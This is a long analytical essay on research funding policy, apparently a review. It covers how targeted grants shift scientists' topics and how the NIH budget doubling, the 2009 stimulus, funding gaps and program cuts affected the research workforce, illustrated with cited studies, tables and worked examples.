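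Suppose a researcher always writes 60% of her papers on topic A and 40% on topic B. She wins a targeted grant for a project on B, and all the papers from that project are on B. The similarity between her earlier papers and the project's papers is 0.55. After the grant, her papers are still split 60–40, so their similarity to her earlier papers is 1. These scores look like a large shift followed by a complete reversion, even though her mix of topics never changed.

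If she had instead won a response-mode grant for A, her main topic, the similarity between her research before and during the grant would have been 0.83. A targeted grant can therefore seem to cause a bigger shift just because the call matched one of the researcher's side topics.

The British comparison still has some value. The same problem affects both types of grant, so the small difference between them may well mean that calls bring side projects forward or attract some new work. But the reversion is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the researchers counted as returning to their earlier topics may never have left them.

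RoRI examined papers that acknowledged a targeted grant separately from the researchers' whole portfolios. The grant papers had a more distinctive topical focus. But across everything the researchers published before, during and after the grant, the shifts in topic were more limited. They were also gradual, and about as large as the shifts among people with non-targeted grants.

These results fit the British ones better than the two summaries suggest. Madsen and Nielsen found a larger shift under targeted funding when they compared earlier work with the grant's own papers, and RoRI also found that such papers stood out. The difference largely disappeared when RoRI included the researchers' other work. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* found a similar loss at an earlier stage, between project descriptions and the resulting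 papers. Although the studies cover different countries and fields, they suggest that a call's influence weakens from the project description to the grant's papers, and again from those papers to everything the researcher publishes.

A further result from the British study counts against the idea that targeted grants commonly leave people with an additional line of work. If researchers kept the funder's topic alongside their old ones, their portfolios should become more diverse. One common index of diversity is

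D = 1 − Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of a researcher's papers on topic i. For someone with 80% of her papers on one topic and 20% on another, D is 0.32. If she adds a third topic and her shares become 70%, 10% and 20%, it rises to 0.46. Madsen and Nielsen found no evidence that targeted funding made portfolios more diverse. A researcher could still have stayed on the new topic by dropping an old one, which would leave her diversity about the same.

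### How far researchers move, and where they go

RoRI's main result describes how large and how abrupt the shifts in topic were, but leaves open whether the calls affected their direction. Suppose two chemists each write 90% of their papers on catalysts, and five years later both are down to 60%. One has shifted the other 30% to battery recycling, the topic of a call she won, and the other to whatever interested him next. Their shifts are equally large, but the call may have determined the first chemist's new topic.

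This possibility matters because scientists often change topics without any call. A funder may be unable to make them move more than they otherwise would but still influence where they go when they do move, which would be a cheaper and less disruptive way to build up a topic. Myers, Popp and colleagues, and the Swedish study can all detect such an effect because they compare papers with the topic the funder wanted.

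A study of portfolios can detect a shared move to a new topic or miss it, depending on the order in which the analyst averages. Suppose many people in a targeted program moved to battery recycling, while response-mode grant holders moved equally far but in many directions. If the analyst first measures how far each person moved and then takes the average, the two groups look the same. If she first adds up each group's papers by topic, battery recycling will stand out in the targeted program, while the response-mode grant holders' moves will mostly cancel out.

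The project behind the Norwegian and Swiss study has also worked with a larger sample, which includes data from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. Brady, Traag and colleagues describe this work in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, an abstract for a 2025 conference. They had collected more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programs and more than 80,000 from 70 non-targeted ones. For each grant, they compared how likely the lead researcher was to publish on each topic before and after the award, and used the changes under non-targeted funding as a baseline.

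Their initial results suggested "a close alignment between publishing practices and targeted research funding". This and RoRI's later, seemingly opposite findings for Norway and Switzerland can both be true if the programs mostly funded researchers already working on the topics. If a polar research program funds polar researchers, for example, its funding and their papers will match closely, but no one will have changed topic.

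The statistical method Brady and colleagues used could hide some real movement. Most researchers publish too little for their topic shares to be reliable, so the method pulls each estimate slightly towards what is typical. In a hypothetical example, the typical share for a topic is 1%, and this expectation counts as much as two papers. If a researcher goes from none out of five papers on the topic before the grant to two out of five afterwards, the raw increase is 40 percentage points and the adjusted increase is about 29. For someone who goes from none out of 50 to 20 out of 50, the raw increase is also 40 points, but the adjusted increase is 38. The adjustment is sensible because two papers could be a fluke, but it shrinks the apparent moves of people who publish little, including many early-career researchers.

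Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, made the Norwegian and Swiss result sound more definite than it was. Its headline was fairly careful, saying that the study cast doubt on lasting effects, but the article opened by saying the study had concluded that targeted calls do not shift what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI had reported no clear evidence that targeted funding led to larger shifts than non-targeted funding. The topics of both groups changed, and failing to find a clear difference between them does not show that no difference exists.

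RoRI warned against reading the findings as proof that targeted funding is ineffective. It noted that funders use the label for programs with very different aims and designs, so the effects may vary too. The study also covered only publications. A program meant to get researchers to work with hospitals or companies could have succeeded without changing the topics of their papers.

### Newcomers to energy research

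American energy grants give the best evidence that a program's design affects what grant holders study afterward. Popp and colleagues found that after funding, the work of funded scientists shifted toward the grant's topic more than the work of matched controls did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a part of the Department of Energy that backs risky energy technology and explicitly tries to attract scientists new to clean energy. It was smaller for general calls from NSF's traditional directorates. Because Popp and colleagues used the same approach for all of these programs, the differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between two separate studies.

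ARPA-E may be better at getting people to change topic, but the people it recruits also have more room to move. An incumbent's papers might go from 0.7 to 0.75 in similarity to the grant's topic, while a newcomer's might go from 0.2 to 0.4. A program that funds mostly newcomers would then show a bigger average effect than one that funds mostly incumbents, even if each kind of researcher responded the same way to both programs. Comparing newcomers under ARPA-E with newcomers under NSF would show how much ARPA-E's design adds.

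The difference between newcomers and incumbents could also explain much of the contrast with Norway and Switzerland. If the programs there mostly supported people who already worked on the topic, RoRI had little movement to detect. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* cites an earlier conclusion that funding the people already working on a topic is the most effective way to promote research on it. That may be right for a funder that wants good papers soon, but the ARPA-E result shows that a funder that wants more people in the field can attract at least some.

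The main result from Popp and colleagues is less informative about whether grant holders stay with a topic than about whether they move to it, because it does not separate papers written with the grant from papers written after it ended. Popp had earlier found that energy papers can appear up to ten years after the funding that led to them, so papers from the grants could make up most of the record for a long time. The movement still shows that the scientists did more than put the funder's vocabulary into their proposals. But newcomers have another subject to return to, so the program that moves its grant holders the most could also have the lowest retention rate.

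The choice of controls also makes the energy result look more favorable than the NIH one. Some of the difference between funded scientists and matched controls may come from applying, or from interests the funded scientists already had. Myers avoided both problems by comparing winning applicants with losing ones. In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin found that scientists who entered a Swiss grant competition widened their knowledge base and their network of collaborators whether or not they won. The same behavior could therefore appear as a lasting effect in a study that uses matched controls and as a fading effect in a study that compares winners with losers.

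### What an average hides

The four studies report averages as their main results, not retention rates, and the same average can describe very different groups of people. Suppose that five years after a program ends, its topic accounts for 8% of the average grant holder's papers. Out of 100 grant holders, eight might be working on nothing else while the other 92 have left the topic, or all 100 might be devoting about one paper in twelve to it. A funder that hoped to start a new field would probably prefer the first outcome, because eight committed people can train students and review each other's work.

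The average does put a ceiling on how many people can have stayed. Let m be the average share of papers on the topic, and let t be the share that a researcher needs in order to count as retained. Everyone who is retained adds at least t to the total, so

retention rate ≤ m / t

If the average share is 8% and the threshold is 20%, at most 40% of the researchers stayed. The average gives no useful minimum, because if every researcher were at 8%, none would reach the threshold. The formula also needs shares of papers. A similarity score cannot replace m, because a paper can score fairly high against a call without being on its topic.

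The NIH result may therefore miss a lasting change among a minority of winners. Suppose winners' papers were 10 points closer to the call than losers' papers during the grant, and 90% of the winners then went all the way back while 10% stayed where they were. The average difference would fall to one point, which in most data sets would be impossible to tell apart from zero. The analyst would correctly report that the average effect had faded, even though a tenth of the winners had changed topic for good.

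The question could be answered in most of these studies with existing data. An analyst with a score for every researcher in every year can publish the whole distribution, separately for newcomers and incumbents, instead of the mean. Readers could then distinguish a program with a small group of committed newcomers from one in which everybody kept a slight interest.

### When the grant ends but the field's money does not

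Researchers might leave a topic after a targeted grant ends because nobody else will pay for the work. Alzheimer's research in the United States provides a test of this explanation, because many researchers received short targeted awards while total funding for the field was growing.

Congress passed the National Alzheimer's Project Act in 2011, and a national plan followed in 2012. In *Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Research Update*, Hodes (2024) describes the plan as a call to accelerate research and improve care. Hodes directed the National Institute on Aging (NIA), the part of NIH that leads this work. NIH's yearly spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $600 million in 2015 to more than $3 billion in the early 2020s.

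NIA used some of the money to bring in people from other fields, partly through administrative supplements, which Kelley (2024), in *NIA Division of Neuroscience Updates*, defines as additional funds that a researcher requests during the current period of an existing grant. From the late 2010s, NIA offered supplements for Alzheimer's work to people whose NIH grants were about something else. For example, a biologist with a grant on how blood vessels age could ask for a year of extra money to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in the same mice.

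Myers wrote in his essay that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. The supplements come fairly close. The biologist can easily try out the new topic because she keeps her laboratory, her animals and her main grant. She can also drop it easily, since she never gave up the old one. Whether she stays will depend mostly on how the two topics compare once the supplement has run out.

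For several years, that comparison favored Alzheimer's. NIA funded Alzheimer's applications further down its ranking than other applications, so a researcher with some first results had a good chance of getting a full grant. One would expect many supplement holders to stay under these conditions. But if the biologist wins a five-year Alzheimer's grant, she has moved from a small targeted grant to a large one, and a funder could not learn from her staying what happens when the money for a topic runs out.

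A follow-up would also need a comparison group, such as similar researchers whose supplement requests NIA turned down, because a rapidly growing budget attracts researchers whether or not they receive a supplement.

With such a comparison, the Alzheimer's case would help explain the fading in Myers's data, because both cases involve NIH and biomedical researchers who already had their own subjects. If most supplement holders stayed in Alzheimer's research while RFA winners drifted away from their new topics, the most likely reason would be that only the supplement holders had more grants to apply for on their new topic. If supplement holders also returned to their old subjects despite plentiful Alzheimer's funding, then researchers' attachment to those subjects and expertise in them probably matter more than the supply of grants.

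## The NIH budget doubling and the years after 2003

Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then almost stopped raising it. This changed the supply of grants for nearly every US biomedical researcher, whatever their topic. The increase was general funding, and much of it went to response-mode grants, so researchers didn't have to change topic to get it. Their later choices are therefore weak evidence on whether people keep a topic that a funder has chosen, but better evidence on how a surge and then a plateau in funding affect a research workforce. These effects matter for targeted funding too, because a newcomer whose targeted grant has ended usually has to find the next one in the general competition.

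The NIH budget grew from $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003, with increases of 14% to 16% every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2023). Research also became more expensive, so purchasing power grew by only 66%, according to Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), which used a price index for biomedical research. The annual increases then dropped to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget shrank slightly in 2006.

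By 2013 NIH's budget was worth 21.7% less than in 2003, according to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*. Larger increases returned in 2016, but Sekar and Angert (2026) estimate in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* that the 2026 budget is still 10.3% below the 2003 peak. According to the Congressional Research Service, the budget briefly passed that peak in 2023, but only if ARPA-H, a new health agency inside NIH, is counted.

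The table uses figures from NIH's Data Book to show how competition changed for research project grants, the agency's main type of grant. Awards include renewals won in competition. The last column shows what NIH paid for the later years of grants it had already made.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Spending on that year's awards ($ million) | Spending on earlier grants ($ million) |
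|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31% | 1,939 | 5,474 |
| 1999 | 26,408 | 8,556 | 32% | 2,515 | 5,822 |
| 2000 | 27,798 | 8,765 | 32% | 2,912 | 6,715 |
| 2001 | 28,368 | 9,098 | 32% | 3,032 | 7,941 |
| 2002 | 30,068 | 9,396 | 31% | 3,183 | 9,135 |
| 2003 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 30% | 3,517 | 10,029 |
| 2004 | 40,861 | 10,052 | 25% | 3,562 | 10,784 |
| 2005 | 43,069 | 9,599 | 22% | 3,396 | 10,997 |
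| 2006 | 45,688 | 9,128 | 20% | 3,358 | 11,052 |
| 2007 | 47,455 | 10,100 | 21% | 3,788 | 11,005 |

While the budget doubled, the success rate hardly changed, because awards and applications rose together. The rate then fell by a third between 2003 and 2006, as awards dropped by 12% and applications rose by 32%. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the drop in awards would have lowered the success rate only to 26%, so about two thirds of the fall came from the extra applications.

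Comparing retention rates between programs that ended at different times is risky because the success rate of grant applications changed. A newcomer whose targeted grant ran out in 2003 faced a 30% success rate for new applications. By 2006 the rate was 20%, so fewer newcomers would probably have stayed on the topic even if they were just as interested in it.

### Commitments from earlier years

NIH generally pays for a grant one year at a time, so each new grant uses up part of the next few budgets. In a hypothetical example, a funder makes four-year grants that cost $1 million a year. With a steady budget of $40 million, it supports 40 grants at a time and makes 10 new ones each year. Its budget then doubles over five years and stays at $80 million.

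| Year | Budget ($ million) | Committed to earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| 2 | 53 | 36 | 17 |
| 3 | 61 | 43 | 18 |
| 4 | 70 | 51 | 19 |
| 5 | 80 | 54 | 26 |
| 6 | 80 | 63 | 17 |
| 7 | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| 8 | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| 9 | 80 | 54 | 26 |

In year 6 the budget is as high as it has ever been, yet the funder makes about a third fewer new grants than the year before. The general rule is

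N(t) = N(t − L) + [B(t) − B(t − 1)] / c

where N is the number of new grants, L is how many years a grant lasts, B is the budget and c is the yearly cost of a grant. The funder can replace the grants that have just expired and add as many as the growth in its budget allows. Once growth stops, only replacement is left. In year 6 that means replacing the 17 grants made in year 2, when the budget was much smaller.

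Inflation makes the drop worse. If research costs rise by 3.5% and the funder raises its existing grants to match, $80 million pays for only 77 grants. All three lost grants are new ones, so the number of new grants falls from 17 to 14.

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Diaz (2012) used equations of this kind in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* and concluded that a modest change in a budget can have a dramatic effect on researchers. The size of the effect depends on the funder keeping its earlier promises. They also assumed how researchers and universities react instead of estimating those reactions from data.

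NIH's spending figures fit the basic idea. Between 2003 and 2006, its total spending on research project grants, excluding those to small businesses, rose by about $950 million. Spending on the later years of existing grants rose by more than that, so NIH spent $159 million less on awards made in 2006 than it had on awards made in 2003.

But the number of awards fell much less than in the example. The budget was still growing a little in 2004 and 2005, and many NIH grants were shorter than four years. In 2006, NIH also paid continuing grants 2.35% less than it had promised and used the savings to fund more new researchers, as Freeman and Van Reenen report. Awards recovered in 2007, four years after their peak, as they would in the example. But NIH held down spending on existing grants again that year, so the match could be a coincidence.

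### Where the extra applications came from

The usual explanation for the surge in applications is that the doubling trained too many people. Universities built laboratories and hired staff because they expected more grants. Admissions to PhD programs in the biomedical sciences rose by 23% in five years, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015). The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18%. In *Science* in 2008, Michael Teitelbaum described a feedback loop in which research grants pay for students and postdocs, so more grants now lead to more applicants later. His article was a policy argument and did not measure how strong this feedback was.

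The feedback is plausible but too slow to explain what happened right after 2003. In 2005, researchers winning their first R01, NIH's standard grant for a researcher's own project, were almost 43 on average, so someone who started a PhD in 1999 was unlikely to be applying for one by 2006.

According to Freeman and Van Reenen's appendix, the number of people applying for R01s and similar grants rose from about 20,000 in 2003 to 22,900 in 2006. Nearly three quarters of the increase came from researchers who had already held NIH funding. The number of these experienced applicants who received no grant rose from about 7,400 to 10,400 a year.

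Many of the applicants were probably reapplying after a rejection. Suppose 100 laboratories each need one four-year grant, and every laboratory without a grant applies each year. If the funder can support 80 laboratories, 20 grants expire each year. Those 20 laboratories join the 20 that already lack a grant, so 40 apply for 20 awards and half succeed. If the funder can support only 72, 18 grants expire each year and 28 laboratories already lack a grant, so 46 apply for 18 awards and 39% succeed. Awards have fallen by 10% and applications have risen by 15%, although the number of laboratories hasn't changed.

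Researchers may also write more proposals at once. Freeman and Van Reenen model someone who wants a single grant worth V, has a chance p of winning with each proposal, and pays a cost c to write one. The expected gain is pV − c from one proposal and p(2 − p)V − 2c from two, so the second is worth writing if

p(1 − p) > c / V

If writing a proposal takes effort worth a tenth of the grant, a star researcher with a 90% chance of winning writes only one. The chance that her first proposal would fail and a second would win is p(1 − p), or 0.09, which is too low to justify the extra effort. If her chance of winning falls to 70%, that figure rises to 0.21, and she writes two. A researcher whose chance falls below 10% stops applying. The model explains how falling odds can produce more applications, mostly from good researchers, but it limits everyone to two proposals and ignores risk aversion.

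The average number of submissions behind each new R01 rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007, which supports the model, but the number of applications per applicant in a single year rose only from 1.23 to 1.27. Both figures can be right because NIH's success-rate statistics count a proposal and its revisions as one application if they arrive in the same fiscal year. Repeated attempts over several years therefore seem to have mattered more than submitting many projects at the same time.

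Shorter grants also increased the number of applications, because researchers with a two-year grant have to apply for new funding twice as often as those with a four-year one. The R21, a small grant for exploratory work, accounted for 42% of the growth in research project applications between 2003 and 2006. FASEB's *NIH Funding Trends Slide Deck 2019 Update* (2019) also notes NIH's greater use of short awards.

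People trained during the doubling would have started applying for grants later. Applications reached about 54,000 in 2016, although NIH's purchasing power had declined for most of the time since 2003. This would be expected if these trainees were running laboratories by then, but the application counts do not show when applicants trained.

### The stimulus of 2009

NIH funding surged a second time, much more briefly, after Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act in 2009 to stimulate the economy. The act gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of a regular budget of around $30 billion. NIH received more than 20,000 applications for one new scheme, the Challenge Grants, and made 892 awards.

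NIH also used stimulus money for proposals that reviewers had judged good but that fell just below the funding cut-off. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, compared these with projects funded from NIH's regular budget. Per dollar, the stimulus projects produced papers with 13.8% less citation impact. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% by citations, but no more likely to produce nothing. Stimulus-funded R01 grants yielded 19% fewer papers per dollar than regular R01 grants.

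Park and colleagues also measured how closely the papers matched the aims of the original funding notice, and the stimulus projects did worse on this too. They treat all these differences as signs of what NIH looks for when it selects projects. The funding terms could also be a cause, because the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute asked applicants to fit projects planned for four or five years into two, and a shortened project may well leave out some of its original aims.

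The stimulus did little to bring in new researchers. Other things being equal, stimulus money was more likely than the regular budget to go to researchers who had held NIH grants before. That would make the stimulus a poor way to build up a new topic, even if it helped established laboratories.

There seems to be no study of what these researchers worked on after the two years. Roeder's *Researchers Tap into a New Source of Government Dollars* describes one of them, the Harvard epidemiologist I-Min Lee. Her study of exercise in cancer patients had missed the cut-off for funding before the stimulus paid for it, and she was already wondering what would happen when the money ran out.

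The general competition got harder. Applications for research project grants rose from 43,140 in 2009 to 51,313 in 2012, while the success rate fell from 21% to 18%, then to 17% in 2013, when automatic budget cuts hit NIH. The application counts exclude stimulus grants, according to the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018). Some of the extra applicants must have been stimulus grant holders looking for their next grant. Others may have been among the 19,000 or more unsuccessful Challenge Grant applicants, who could rework their finished proposals. If so, the surge made later competition harder partly by drawing in people it never funded.

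### Whether topics changed

Freeman and Van Reenen suspected that low success rates for grant applications make science more conservative, because researchers turn to manageable, fashionable topics that reviewers will support. They had no data on topics and offered this only as a possibility. NIH's shift towards clinical research doesn't settle the question, since it was under way long before the doubling.

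A rough check is possible with the grant spending of NIH's institutes, most of which cover a group of diseases. These are the shares of all grant money before the doubling, at its end and after ten lean years, calculated from the Data Book:

| Institute | 1998 | 2003 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16.3% | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| Heart, lung and blood | 12.2% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Allergy and infectious diseases (NIAID) | 9.9% | 10.1% | 12.3% |
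| Diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases | 7.4% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Mental health | 5.7% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Aging | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

Apart from NIAID's, the shares hardly changed, so neither the surge nor the plateau moved much money between broad groups of diseases. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, found similar inertia across 46 diseases. The best predictor of a disease's NIH funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008. After accounting for that, they found no statistically significant association between changes in how much harm a disease did and its funding. Neither measure would detect researchers changing topics within a disease.

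NIAID is the exception because of biodefense. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress gave NIH large sums for research on possible bioweapons, and most of the money went through NIAID. This was targeted funding within the general increase. In 2004, after the doubling ended, NIAID's grant spending rose by 27%, compared with 4% for the rest of NIH. The NIAID figure covers everything the institute funds, including HIV research, so it reflects the biodefense money only indirectly.

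There is some evidence that this money changed what microbiologists worked on, or at least how they described their work. In 2005 more than 700 of them signed an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. It reported that NIAID had awarded about 30 grants mentioning a handful of bioweapons agents, such as anthrax and plague, in the five years to 2000 and nearly 500 in the next four, while grants for many other bacteria had declined. The signatories were campaigning against this policy, and NIH's leaders replied that the biodefense money had been added to the budget, not diverted from other research. The count also doesn't distinguish laboratories that switched to anthrax from those that relabelled their existing work.

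NIAID kept its larger share of the NIH budget, which was 13% in 2017. Because the institute was still receiving the money, its share cannot show how many researchers would have stayed in biodefense without that funding. If budgets change as little as Ballreich and colleagues found, a topic can last for decades because it has a place in the budget, whether or not researchers are committed to it.

### Whether the abrupt stop was to blame

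Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign that the doubling produced extra output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of American papers up to 2005, although they received a larger share of the research money. Defenders of the doubling can argue that it produced a lot of good science and that the damage came from ending it so suddenly, but the first claim is hard to test.

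Those figures probably stop too early. If the lag between funding and papers is six or seven years, as Crespi and Geuna estimated, many of the papers from the doubling appeared between 2005 and 2010. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) also found that more NIH funding for a research area leads to more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. The extra $13 billion a year therefore probably produced some benefit, but this evidence doesn't show that it did as much good as slower growth would have done.

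Hur and colleagues compared surveys from before and during the doubling and found that postdocs stayed longer in their positions but did not publish more on average, although permanent residents did. Total output could still have risen, because there were more postdocs. The surveys cover people with American PhDs, but much of the growth came from foreign-born postdocs, about half of whom had trained abroad.

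The second half of the defense, about the sudden stop, is partly right. The success rate stayed around 30% until the doubling ended and fell immediately afterwards. But a workforce that has grown quickly faces a shock whenever growth stops. Freeman and Van Reenen describe it with a standard formula for investment:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) · K(t − 1)

Suppose there are 1,000 scientists, 5% leave each year and 50 newcomers replace them. If the workforce grows by 100 a year to reach 1,500 in five years, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once growth stops, it needs only 75 a year, so more than half of the openings disappear even though research is at a record level. If the same growth takes 20 years, the number of newcomers peaks at 99 a year before falling to 75.

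Freeman and Van Reenen favor gradual growth because they assume that rapid expansion is disproportionately disruptive, so that building five laboratories at once causes more than five times the trouble of building one. They acknowledge that a sudden jump would be better if the main costs were fixed and irreversible, but they consider this unlikely. They did not measure these costs for NIH.

To keep the success rate at 30% with the applications it received in 2006, NIH would have needed about 13,700 awards instead of 9,128. At that year's average cost, the extra awards would have taken $1.7 billion in their first year. If NIH had added that many awards every year and each ran for four years, the extra cost would eventually have reached almost $7 billion a year, a quarter of NIH's budget. This estimate is too high, because with more awards fewer people would have been reapplying. But the smaller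 increases that Congress might realistically have agreed to would have slowed the fall in the success rate rather than prevented it.

Some of the problems were also older than the doubling. In 1987 there was about one postdoc for every two tenured faculty members in the life sciences, and by 1999 there were three for every four. Among successful first-time R01 applicants, the share who won with their original proposal, without revision, fell from 86% in 1980 to 61% in 1998, and then to 49% during the doubling. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014) blames a long-standing assumption that biomedical science would grow rapidly forever. On that view, the doubling postponed the crisis and made it bigger, and a later or gentler stop would still have left too many people competing for the money.

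The combined budget of NIH's institutes and centers grew again, by 13%, between 2015 and 2017, but the success rate only rose from 18% to 19%. This slow recovery suggests, though only weakly, that the sudden stop in growth was not the whole problem. The success rate rose so little partly because NIH increased its average award by 16% instead of making many more awards.

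## How funding gaps and terminated grants push people out of research

After NIH's budget stopped growing in 2003, more laboratories had to wait for their next grant. A professor with a permanent job can usually wait, but a postdoc or technician paid from the old grant often has to leave. If enough of them leave, the laboratory may stop working on a topic even though nobody there has lost interest in it.

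Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied what happens to people in research when grant money arrives late. They looked only at R01 grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that NIH renewed. R01 grants usually run for four or five years, after which the holder can apply for a renewal. In about 20% of cases, more than 30 days passed between the end of the old funding and the start of the new. Half of these gaps lasted longer than about 88 days.

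Reviewers eventually approved every grant in the sample, so the study doesn't compare successful laboratories with failed ones. Some delays happen because Congress passes the federal budget late, which has nothing to do with the laboratory. Others happen because reviewers reject the first renewal application, and each resubmission raised the chance of a gap by 12 percentage points. Resubmissions could be a sign of a weaker laboratory, but the main results hardly changed when Tham and colleagues compared grants with the same number of resubmissions.

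### Who leaves during a gap

Tham and colleagues used university payment records to identify who had worked on each laboratory's grants in the year before the R01 expired. They linked these people to US tax records and compared laboratories that had a funding gap with those that did not, before and after the expiry. The sample included about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several.

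The table shows how many percentage points a gap added to the chance that someone had no earnings in the United States, averaged over the next five years. The last column covers people who also did not appear in the 2020 census and so had probably moved abroad.

| Group | No US earnings | Standard error | No US earnings and not in the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in single-R01 laboratories | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
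| Faculty | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Other staff | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Everyone in multiple-R01 laboratories | −0.9 | 0.9 | not reported |

In single-R01 laboratories without a funding gap, the share of people with no US earnings rose by 8.1 percentage points, from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later. A gap added 3 points to that rise. Tham and colleagues describe the overall effect as an increase of almost 40%, which is relative to the 8.1-point rise and is not the share of staff who left.

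Ordinary turnover was much larger than the effect of a gap. The share of people working at a US university fell from about 90% in the year of expiry to about 60% five years later. A gap immediately lowered the share by another 5 points, but after two years the share in laboratories without a gap had fallen to the same level. So gaps mostly made people leave universities sooner, though a smaller number left the US workforce who would otherwise have stayed. People affected by a gap who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than their continuously funded peers.

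The evidence that people left science altogether is weaker. Tham and colleagues report that 96% of the effect on postdocs and graduate students came from people who had no US earnings and no publication in a given year. But junior researchers often go a year without publishing. Babina and colleagues used similar university records, in which graduate students and postdocs averaged 0.18 papers a year, so at most 18% could have published in a typical year. Many of those who moved abroad may therefore still have been doing research.

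Oddly, longer gaps also did not do more damage. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no US earnings by 4.5 percentage points, and longer ones by only 1.1 points. The difference could be due to chance, given the sample sizes. Or people may leave because they don't know whether the money will come, in which case the eventual length of the gap matters less. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required the university to warn staff six months ahead if it had not secured their funding. Another lost a technician who had already started a new job by the time the grant arrived.

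### Other grants as a buffer

In laboratories with several R01s, a funding gap had no detectable effect on employment, probably because the laboratory head can pay people from another grant until the renewal arrives. Laboratories with only one R01 have little to cut except pay. A year before the grant expired, the median single-R01 laboratory spent $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on outside suppliers. Universities sometimes offer bridge funding, but laboratory heads said the amounts were usually too small to keep people on.

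A laboratory with two grants can use one to cover a gap in the other, but a laboratory with only one grant cannot. Suppose each of two grants pays three people, and one lapses for three months. Keeping everyone employed takes nine person-months of pay from the other grant. If that grant has just started and runs for four years, its budget covers 144 person-months, so filling the gap uses about 6% of it.

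This result also makes the effect in single-R01 laboratories more credible. If interrupted laboratories were simply worse at keeping people, the same pattern should have appeared in laboratories with several grants. But the laboratories with several R01s were about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't prove that a second grant would protect a small laboratory equally well.

A second grant that keeps people in research may not keep them on the topic. Suppose a laboratory has a targeted grant on battery recycling and an R01-style grant on its older work on catalysts. When the targeted grant ends for good, the lab head moves a postdoc onto the catalyst project, so she keeps her job but her next papers are on catalysts. The second grant would protect the topic only if it also allowed work on battery recycling. Tham and colleagues counted how many R01s a laboratory had, not whether they covered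 the same subject, so their study cannot show how often this happens.

Tham and colleagues point out that spreading money over more laboratories could leave each with fewer grants and make them all less stable. A funder that gives 100 newcomers one grant each may attract more people to a topic than one that gives 50 newcomers two each, but its 100 teams would be more vulnerable when a renewal is late.

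### When a whole program loses money

A second grant from the same program helps little if the program is cut. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied large, temporary drops in the budgets of federal research programs, such as the one for cardiovascular disease. They counted a drop as a shock if the program's funding fell by at least 40% in one year, later returned to its earlier level, and had not changed by more than 30% in either of the two years before the drop.

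They compared 61 programs that had such a shock with 210 that never had a drop that large. Their data covered everyone paid from research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. About 1,300 people had received more than half of their funding from a program that had a shock, and 16,700 had relied on the other programs.

Babina and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that Congress was cutting fields that had run out of good ideas and would have produced less anyway. The budgets recovered, usually within three years, and they found no change in the number of patents or high-tech start-ups in the corresponding areas of the wider economy, where most companies don't depend on federal grants.

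The programs recovered, but the people who had relied on them did not fully recover. Their federal funding fell by about 28% and stayed lower for years. The drop was about 39% for people whose grants were at least two years old and 20% for those with newer grants, who had less need to find money right away. The cut also lowered people's chances of working at a university by about 30% of the average rate. This effect was larger and lasted longer than the one Tham and colleagues found, perhaps because the R01 laboratories they studied got their money back.

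The effects on what people produced went in different directions:

| Outcome | Change after a cut | Main group affected |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Down 15% | Faculty |
| Chance of founding or joining a new high-tech company in a given year | Down 80% | Graduate students and postdocs |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled | Faculty, graduate students and postdocs |

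The percentages for companies and patents look large because both are rare. Only 0.23% of people in the sample patented anything in a typical year, so a doubling means about one more inventor per 400 people. The fall in total publications is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allowed for similarities between people in the same department or funding program. The falls in basic research papers, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals were more robust. Basic research papers fell by 26%, while papers that patents later cited rose by 29%.

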